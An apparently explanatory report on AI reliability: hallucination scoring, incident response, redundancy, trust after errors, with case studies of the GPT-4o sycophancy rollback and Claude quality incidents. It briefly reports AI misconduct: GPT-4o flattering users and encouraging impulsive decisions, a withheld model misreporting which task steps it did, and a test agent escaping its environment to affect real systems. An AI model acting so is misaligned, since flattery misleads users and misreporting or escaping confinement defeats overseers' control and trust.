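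The proposed remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks and state the rule in each question. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is Wang's formula rearranged. For t = 75%, a mistake loses 3 points.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict.

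| Model | Usual scoring, alone | Usual scoring, with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, alone | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered all four models' scores under the usual scoring, but raised them when the researchers told the models they would lose one point for each mistake. Most of this change comes from the penalty itself, since the safeguard also raised all four scores when the researchers deducted the point without announcing it. But announcing the penalty did change the models' behaviour. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 under the unannounced penalty and 0.18 under the announced one. At announced penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without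 the safeguard.

Moon's experiments raise doubts about how far models follow a rule to abstain when their confidence is below a stated threshold. In 12 versions of four small open models, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it decreased it by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. A high abstention rate may therefore show only that the prompt mentioned abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that their much larger models abstained more as the threshold rose, so Moon's result may not apply to those models.

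Training one model to follow any stated threshold also seems hard. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites two earlier attempts that ran into difficulty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a mistake. This method worked, but models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained for many.

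Another objection is that developers could teach models to abstain without changing the benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, which favours reform, accepts that new scoring would be helpful but not essential if training alone brought the error rate on a demanding abstention benchmark below 10%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also points out that the original 2025 paper blames both missing knowledge and bad incentives without separating their effects by experiment.

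The arithmetic showing that guessing can raise a score is correct, and the training experiments suggest that incentives matter. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. The evidence that public benchmarks affect the behaviour of finished models is weaker. These experiments changed the training reward directly, so they can't show how much models would improve if only the leaderboards changed.

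Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can instead abstain when it is uncertain. Both can be right, since a model that often says "I don't know" makes fewer false statements but answers fewer questions.

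### The price of caution

In the *Nature* experiment, the safeguard cut Grok 4's wrong answers from 47% of questions to 15%, but also cut its correct answers from 49% to 36%, as calculated from the scores with and without an unannounced penalty. It prevented about five mistakes for every two correct answers lost. That is worthwhile if a mistake does more than about 0.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, as it would in medicine, but someone who wants ideas for a quiz might prefer the guesses.

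Telling a model to be careful can also stop it from answering questions it could have got right. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that, in a small 50-item test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no unsupported claims when told to abstain if unsure, but they also abstained on 10% of the answerable items.

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay by a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argues that confidence thresholds would spoil the experience for users. The version in Stuff adds that judging confidence takes more computing than guessing. The *Nature* safeguard, for example, runs the model three times for each question. The essay's title exaggerates, because a company could reserve the extra checks for questions about medicine or money. Still, the extra computing gives companies a reason to leave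 them out.

False warnings also make users less likely to check later ones. A user who checks ten warnings and finds nine correct answers has a good reason to skip the eleventh. As an invented example, suppose a warning light flags 80 of an assistant's 100 errors and users check 90% of the answers it flags. If they recognize every error they check, they catch 72. The operator then makes the light more sensitive, so that it flags 95 errors but also far more correct answers, and users start checking only half of what it flags. They now catch about 48 errors, but an operator who counted only flagged errors would record an improvement.

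## Limiting damage and restoring service

A user who heeds a warning can reject one wrong answer. If the system keeps making the same mistake, its operator also has to shut the system down, serve customers some other way and repair the damage already done.

Suppose an update to the airline's refund agent makes it pay one customer in ten twice the correct amount. The agent handles 920 refunds a day, and the staff notice the problem after two days and 184 overpayments. They don't know whether the fault is in the model, its instructions or the fare database, and finding out could take a week. If the agent keeps running that week, it will make another 644 overpayments. The staff should therefore immediately withdraw its power to pay refunds, and look for the cause afterwards.

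They needn't switch everything off, since the agent could still answer questions about baggage. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend a response that grows with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action or isolating the system. The software that enforces these limits has to be separate from the agent, so the agent can't disable or change it.

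The airline then needs a fallback. It could return to the agent's previous version, use a simple program that refunds only unused tickets at the price on the receipt, or pass the work to its staff. The simple program handles fewer cases, but its mistakes are easier to predict. Staff can handle unusual cases, but not many at a time.

Suppose the staff normally settle 80 refunds a day and could manage 280. With the agent off, all 1,000 daily requests go to them, so the backlog grows by 720 a day and reaches 2,160 after three days. Once the repaired agent takes back its usual share, the staff can settle 200 old cases a day. They need almost 11 days to clear the backlog, so a resilience curve that measures waiting times would show the service recovering well after the software.

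The fallback also has to be safe. A refund agent can simply stop, but Waymo's cars blocked traffic when they stopped during the San Francisco power cut. A substitute model needs the same tests as the one it replaces, because it may be weaker. For example, the older Claude model that took over flagged requests was easier to deceive than the model it replaced.

### Undoing an agent's actions

How much an operator can repair depends on what the agent did.

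| The agent's action | Repair after a mistake | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Restore the earlier version | Save a copy before each edit |
| Deletes a database | Restore a backup and lose any later changes | Hide the data for 30 days before erasing it |
| Pays a refund | Ask for the money back | Hold large payments for a day |
| Emails a customer | Send a correction | Save a draft for a person to send |
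| Publishes private data | Remove the page, though copies may remain | Require approval first |

For the actions in the lower rows, detecting the mistake afterwards is of limited use, so the check has to come first. Asking a person to confirm an action is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions the person would catch, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 1% of actions are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of them and each check costs $1. If a mistake costs $5 to undo, the check saves an average of 4 cents and isn't worth making. If a mistake loses $5,000 for good, the check saves $40. Requests to confirm trivial actions can also lower d, as false warnings do.

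Pan and colleagues would require such a check for irreversible actions until the other controls have proved effective in real use. They also warn about permission that passes through several agents. Suppose a customer approves a refund to the card used to buy the ticket, and one agent tells another only that "the customer approved the refund". The second agent might refund a different card. The software should compare the refund with the customer's original approval, not with the first agent's summary.

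After an operator restores a database, an AI agent's mistake may remain in the agent's notes. If the agent saved a wrong fare rule last week, for example, it can apply that rule again to the restored data. The operator therefore needs a record of where each note came from and which later notes depend on it.

### When two checks are little better than one

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do a job, so that one can catch or make up for another's failure. As with the two filters against prompt injection, its value depends on whether the parts fail in the same cases:

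P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose checkers A and B each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of errors get past both, or one in 400. If B misses half of the errors that A misses, 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% get past both, or one in 40.

Separate tests can't reveal this tenfold difference, because each checker catches 95% of errors either way. The operator has to run both checkers on the same errors and count the ones that both miss. Out of 10,000 errors, each checker would miss 500. Both would miss about 25 if their misses were independent, and 250 if their misses overlapped as much as in the example.

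Copies of one model are likely to fail in the same cases because they learned from the same data and have the same gaps. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents that used the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, but they give no figure. They also note that most of the recent experiments on agent failures are reported in preprints and use simulated tasks or faults the researchers created. This evidence is enough to reject the 0.25% estimate for two copies of the same model, but not to replace it with another number.

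A different model won't help much either if it has only the information the first one had. A checker that reads only the refund agent's summary of a fare rule can't notice an exception the summary left out, so it would be more useful if it looked up the rule itself. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that if a stage in a chain of agents adds no new information, it only reprocesses what it received and may lose details.

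### A simulated robot that recovers from a sensor fault

An experiment with simulated robots shows more directly why redundant parts should differ. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, controlled each robot with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that decide together. Each network received a random selection of the robot's sensor readings. If one sensor failed, the networks that didn't use it could still suggest sensible movements.

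The ensemble combines the suggestions one at a time and gives more weight to the networks that are more certain. If the combined estimate so far is m with variance V, and the next network suggests a with variance v, then

k = V / (V + v)

new estimate = m + k(a − m)

Suppose the estimate is a joint angle of 10° with a variance of 1, and the next network's output is 20° with a variance of 4. Then k is 0.2, so the estimate moves only to 12°. After each step, the software adjusts every network towards the group's final estimate, and it adjusts the least certain networks the most. No human has to supply the right movement.

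In the main test, the researchers added a constant error to one leg-angle reading on a four-legged robot, which left it unable to walk. Over 100 episodes of retraining, ensembles whose networks each received about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered almost all of their original performance. An ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not recover, and none of the ensembles recovered without retraining. The researchers repeated each test with three random starting points.

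When a sensor failed completely, the system recovered only partially. In another test, noise in two readings grew steadily, and retraining let a simulated running robot travel farther before it collapsed.

Lemmel and colleagues haven't tried the method on a physical robot or with several kinds of sensor fault at once. A hundred episodes of stumbling might break a real robot. The method also depends on the faulty networks being less certain than the healthy ones. If an unfamiliar reading made the faulty networks confidently wrong, as can happen with other AI systems, the rest of the group could learn their mistake.

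### Finding the cause and checking the repair

A failure can appear in a different part of a system from its cause. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of machines that combine software with physical parts, distinguishes a fault in a component or signal from the resulting error in the system's estimate of its own state, and from the failure that follows. In one attack, a sound at the right pitch shakes a drone's gyroscope and biases its readings. The software then misjudges how the drone is turning, and the drone becomes unstable. An investigator who examined only the steering commands would miss the cause.

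Pan and colleagues give an example in which no single part seems to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels to help investigators look beyond the model. The examples here are from the imaginary airline.

| Level | What fails | Example |
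|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, data, tools or infrastructure | The database returns last year's fare |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent's checks, memory, retries or stopping rules | The agent repeats a payment that has already gone through |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's compliance with its limits | The agent pays a card that the customer didn't approve |
| 4. Network and governance | The links between agents, or human oversight | A checking agent relies on the first agent's summary, and nobody reviews its decisions |

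One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which an agent found a network route out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary and affected real systems, with weak oversight from the people in charge. If the developers had closed only the route, the other weaknesses would have remained.

Pan and colleagues recommend learning from failures with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), an established engineering method. Staff record each failure with its severity and the version of the model, tools and settings involved. They then look for the cause, make a change, and compare the failure rate before and after it.

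That comparison requires knowing how much the system was used. Suppose an agent makes 30 bad refunds out of 10,000 before a repair and 20 out of 4,000 afterwards. The number of failures falls by a third, but the failure rate rises from 3 to 5 per 1,000.

Pan and colleagues demonstrate the method on 479 occasions when driverless cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Per mile driven, these events fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, and stayed about level at Zoox. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the events' uneven spread over time, the researchers could no longer distinguish this from no change. They would therefore advise Waymo to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The data are old, and leaving autonomous mode isn't the same as crashing. A car can also drive dangerously without anyone taking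 over.

Pan and colleagues argue that reliability results apply only to the configuration that engineers tested, so a change to the model, data, tools or instructions means retesting whatever it could affect. Repairs count as changes too, so after the airline corrects the double refunds, it has to check that the agent still handles ordinary refunds properly.

Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting self-update as a new version and test it independently. The self-repairing robots change after every step, so nobody could test each update while a robot is walking. A developer could instead limit how far the networks may change and keep the last tested version as a fallback.

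The program reasonably applies methods from other industries, but Pan and colleagues don't show that companies using it have fewer failures. They describe its main controls for agents as sound engineering practice whose effects haven't been measured in the field.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

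OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the launch checks tested for flattery. The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training. A model that flatters users too much can do well in both because people may like flattery. Some expert testers, whose judgment was a more independent signal, said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers.

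The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored the old model but couldn't undo advice people had already received. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

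OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI later called off GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps of a task it had carried out. The model had never reached the public, so OpenAI had no release to reverse.

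OpenAI sometimes releases a model that is worse in some respects than the one it replaces. On October 29, 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than August's model. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The tests found the decline, but OpenAI released the model anyway and published the results.

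### Claude's declines in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic took much longer to notice a problem with its Claude models in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

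Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last bug was in the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for its chips, and it sometimes excluded the most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

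As with the blurred scans, an average can hide a fault like this. Suppose, using invented success rates, that misrouting lowered the success rate from 90% to 70% on 0.8% of requests. The overall rate would fall only to 89.84%. A test would need roughly 140,000 questions to clearly distinguish a drop that small from chance, and it would have to send them through the same faulty routing as real requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

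Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It couldn't reproduce the chip-software bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on September 17, 43 days after the routing error began. The character and chip-software bugs didn't affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, so having several ways to run the model limited the damage.

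Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account of its coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the problems to three changes to the product rather than to the underlying models. The table compares all seven changes by the time between release and repair.

| Change | Released | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 29 | 5 |
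| Claude: wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, with the last platforms later that month | 30 or more |
| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude: chip-software bug (Haiku 3.5 model) | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 | 9–10 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning history | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
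| Claude Code: limits on answer length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic reduced the reasoning deliberately, because its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users, however, preferred to wait longer for better answers.

A bug caused the lost history. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. These checks probably all missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle. Two unrelated internal changes also made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review with all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug,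 but Opus 4.6 did not.

One line added to Claude's instructions limited final answers to about 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of testing found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, which meant the earlier results were out of date. Anthropic then removed the line.

In both years, Anthropic's users noticed the decline before its tests detected it. These are the companies' own accounts, and none includes an estimate of how much harm the bad answers caused.

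### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some of these precautions for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Companies must take technical and organizational measures to achieve this. They must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

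The article is less strict about backups. Companies *may* achieve robustness through redundancy, which *may* include backup or fail-safe plans, so a company could comply by other means. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its operation safely when something abnormal happens or when it goes outside set boundaries. Neither passage sets a maximum recovery time or specifies how independent a backup must be, so two copies of the same model might formally count as redundancy.

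These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. According to the law firm CMS, they will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery from August 2, 2028. An airline's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

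## How a user's trust changes after an error

After the airline fixes its refund agent, the staff who discovered the overpayments may keep checking every refund. How long they do so depends on how much trust they lost because of the error and how quickly correct refunds restore it. Researchers often study this by giving people a long series of answers from a machine and asking after each one how much they trust the machine.

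### The Beta model

The model that Guo and Yang propose uses two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Trust is the good share of the sum:

trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds w_s to α, and a failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent the user's attitude before the first task. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose mean is the fraction α/(α + β).

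In one example, Guo and Yang set w_s to 20 and w_f to 50, so a failure adds 2.5 times as much as a success. Suppose a user starts with α = 100 and β = 50.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| After ten successes | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
| After one failure | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| After 15 more successes | 600 | 100 | 0.86 |

The failure cancels the gains from the last seven or eight successes, but the user needs 15 new ones to make up for it, because each new success changes trust less as the totals grow. In general,

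successes needed = (w_f / w_s) × (α / β)

with α and β taken from just before the failure. Someone whose trust was 0.67 would need only five successes to return to that level, while someone whose trust was 0.95 would need 48.

If the system is right a share r of the time, trust eventually settles at

r × w_s / [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the user's trust settles at 18 ÷ 23 = 0.78. If the user gave successes and failures equal weight, it would settle at 0.90.

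Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' warnings were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used data from the other 38 people, the person's own first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models.

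The fit is good, but it depends partly on asking users to rate their trust. The error rose to 0.085 when the model had only every 25th rating. Guo and Yang also left out information about users' behaviour that the earlier models can normally use, so those models might do better in tests that include it.

The researchers sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers", the largest group, adjusted their trust to the drones' performance, and their trust then stabilized. "Oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four people almost always gave very low ratings. One of the two measures used to sort the participants was the model's own prediction error, so "oscillators" may be little more than people whose trust the model predicted badly.

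The model adds the same amount, w_f, to β after every failure, whether it is a typing error or a lost $5,000, a hesitant mistake or a confident one, a software bug or an attack. The order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. Guo and Yang also acknowledge that they assume the system's ability never changes and the user learns the result of every task immediately.

The assumption of constant ability is a serious problem for a system like the refund agent. After 1,000 correct refunds, trust in the example would be above 0.99. If a faulty update then caused ten errors in the next 100 refunds, trust would still be 0.98. A real employee who noticed ten overpayments in a day would probably react much more strongly, because they would realize something had changed.

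### Why failures count for more

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured gains and losses in trust directly. In their study, 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then took a memory test with 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose the picture they thought they had seen, received a computer's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100.

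| User's first choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In otherwise identical situations, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance, but with very few failures. Yang and colleagues describe one by Lee and Moray (1992), in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and a pump failed only twice in 50 trials. Those failures might have had a large effect just because they were rare. But in the memory test, the computer gave some participants 12 wrong recommendations out of 40, and failures still affected trust more than successes did.

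Some of this imbalance makes sense. Suppose a user thinks a new system is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 95% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 70% of the time. A correct answer raises the probability that the system is the good one from 50% to only 58%, because both kinds are usually right. A wrong answer lowers the probability to 14%, because the poor system makes six times as many mistakes. The user would then need about six correct answers to get back to 50%.

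This argument applies while the user is still learning how reliable the system is. After thousands of answers, the user should have a good idea of how often it is right, and one more error shouldn't need extra weight. In the Beta model the extra weight never goes away, which is why trust settles at 0.78 rather than 0.90. But trust ratings aren't probabilities, so someone who rates a system 78 out of 100 when it is right 90% of the time isn't necessarily making a mistake.

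Participants in the memory test trusted the more accurate computers more. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the computer that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for the one that was right 90% of the time.

Participants' trust also depended on the consequences of an error. When their first choice was right and the recommendation was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the recommendation but only 3.7 if they ignored it, although the computer had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias and find it worrying because the final result doesn't depend only on the machine. A radiologist who overrules a bad recommendation has learned as much about the software as one who follows it and misses a tumour.

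### Errors made with high confidence

The drones and the memory aid gave answers without confidence scores. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) added these scores to a betting game with 60 questions, played for real money. For each question, participants saw an answer and a confidence score from what appeared to be an AI system. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out if they had won.

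The researchers simulated the system and used made-up questions that nobody could look up, so the confidence score was the only useful clue to whether an answer was right. Normally, the system was right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Any answer above 55% was therefore right, and any answer below 45% was wrong. A player who worked this out could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. The control group, which saw only questions of this kind, judged 89% correctly.

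Another group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 normal questions. These players bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged only 78% of the answers correctly. Chance differences between the players in the two groups could explain part of the 2-cent gap. Dhuliawala and colleagues estimated a smaller drop of 1.4 cents when they compared each player's bets before and after the errors.

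The effect lasted for the rest of the game. After question 40, when the players had seen at least 25 normal questions since the errors, they were still betting 5.3 cents, while the control group bet 6.8.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Players | Estimated change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 |
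|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.24), but with 27 players, the study could easily have missed a real drop of half a cent. The result therefore doesn't show that users forgive one confident mistake. Beyond five errors, bets stopped falling but earnings kept dropping, partly because the players got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

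Another 40 players saw five right answers with a confidence of only 10% to 40%. Their bets also fell below the control group's, but by less than the bets of players who had seen five confident errors. After those five questions, they earned 4.2 cents per question, almost as little as the 4.0 cents earned by players who had seen the confident errors, compared with 5.2 cents for the control group. A developer who makes a system sound unsure to protect its reputation may therefore lose less of its users' trust than if it made confident errors, but leave them nearly as badly off.

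Mistrust also spread from one subject to another. In one version of the experiment, users answered both trivia and maths questions, but the AI made confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the confidence scores had remained as useful as before.

A player's history helped predict the next bet. A statistical model that used only the current confidence score was wrong by 2.9 cents on average. The same type of model was wrong by 2.0 cents when it also used the player's earlier bets and results.

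These bets reflect players' confidence in their own judgement as well as their trust in the system. A player who felt certain that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet shows that the player no longer knew when to believe the system, which is a reasonable reaction when its confidence score has just been misleading five times in a row. The game took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that the reaction might be weaker in people who use a system only occasionally.

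### Easy tasks and early errors

An error on an easy task could reduce a user's trust more than an error on a hard one. Users may doubt that a system that fails at something easy can handle harder tasks, just as they might doubt the harder calculations of a colleague who gets a simple sum wrong. An error on an easy task is also harder to excuse, because the user can see what the right answer was.

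The memory test provides some evidence for this. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when the user's first choice had been right and they changed it on the computer's advice, and by 4.2 points when their first choice had also been wrong. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and users may have been reacting to the harm of losing a right answer rather than to how easy the question was. A better test would compare equally harmful errors on easy and hard questions.

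The evidence is stronger that success on easy tasks raises trust less. A right recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected the user's mistake and by 1.2 when the user already had the right answer. This makes it harder for a machine to keep the trust of someone who can do the task alone. If such a user always sticks to their own right answers, the machine has to be right about 76% of the time for the 1.2-point gains to balance the 3.7-point losses from its errors. If the user's own answers are wrong and they always follow the machine, 69% is enough.

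Judging an AI system by its mistakes on easy tasks can be misleading, because what is easy for a person may be hard for a machine, and vice versa. In the betting game, players became more cautious about trivia after the system made errors in maths, although its performance on trivia hadn't changed.

The Beta model predicts that early errors cause a larger immediate drop in trust. With the same values as before, a failure on the first task lowers trust from 0.67 to 0.50. After ten successes, a failure lowers it by 0.11, and after 100 successes by only 0.02. The drone experiment fits this prediction, since most people's trust changed a lot at the beginning and then stabilized. According to Guo and Yang, earlier studies also found that the timing and size of a robot's errors affect trust. The betting game can't show whether timing matters because the misleading scores always began at question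 11. To test this, researchers would have to compare the same errors at the start and end of the game.

In the model, ten successes and one failure lead to a trust of 0.75 in any order, so an early error does no lasting extra damage. But this assumes that the user keeps using the system. Suppose the user gives up when trust falls below 0.6. If the failure comes first, trust drops to 0.50 and the user leaves before seeing the ten successes. If it comes last, trust is 0.75 and the user stays. Participants in an experiment usually have to continue to the end, so laboratory studies may underestimate how much an early error matters to people who are free to leave.

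### Whether people judge machines more harshly

The best-known claim about errors and trust is that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen a statistical algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

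This aversion can cost people money. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (2021), a forensic science review, participants had money at stake and showed the aversion in two kinds of forecasting. In one, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

One common explanation is that people expect machines, unlike human forecasters, to be almost perfect, so a machine's mistake surprises them more. Psychologists call this expectation the perfect automation schema.

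Researchers also disagree about what counts as aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some apply the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognizably the best option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of algorithms. The difference matters after an error because someone who abandons a new forecasting program after one bad forecast may just be cautious if they have no evidence that it is better than the alternatives.

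A recent experiment in the Netherlands found the opposite of what the claim predicts. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026; not the Guo cited earlier) had 40 people build block structures with instructions from a teammate. Half had a human teammate, and half had a humanlike robot called Navel. The first round went well, and in the second the teammate made a scripted mistake. The table shows the average trust scores after each of these rounds.

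| | Human, before the mistake | Human, after | Robot, before the mistake | Robot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 6.19 | 4.39 |
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 3.36 | 4.54 |
| Willingness to rely | 6.10 | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.34 |
| Overall trust | 5.94 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.42 |

Overall trust fell by 1.3 points for the human and by only 0.3 for the robot, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But people's opinion of the robot's competence fell by 1.8 points, almost as much as for the human, which suggests they didn't excuse its mistake. They also came to see the robot as much more benevolent, perhaps because they were getting used to it, and this offset most of the loss in the overall score. Willingness to rely on the robot started lower than for the human, so it had less room to fall, and it ended at the same level.

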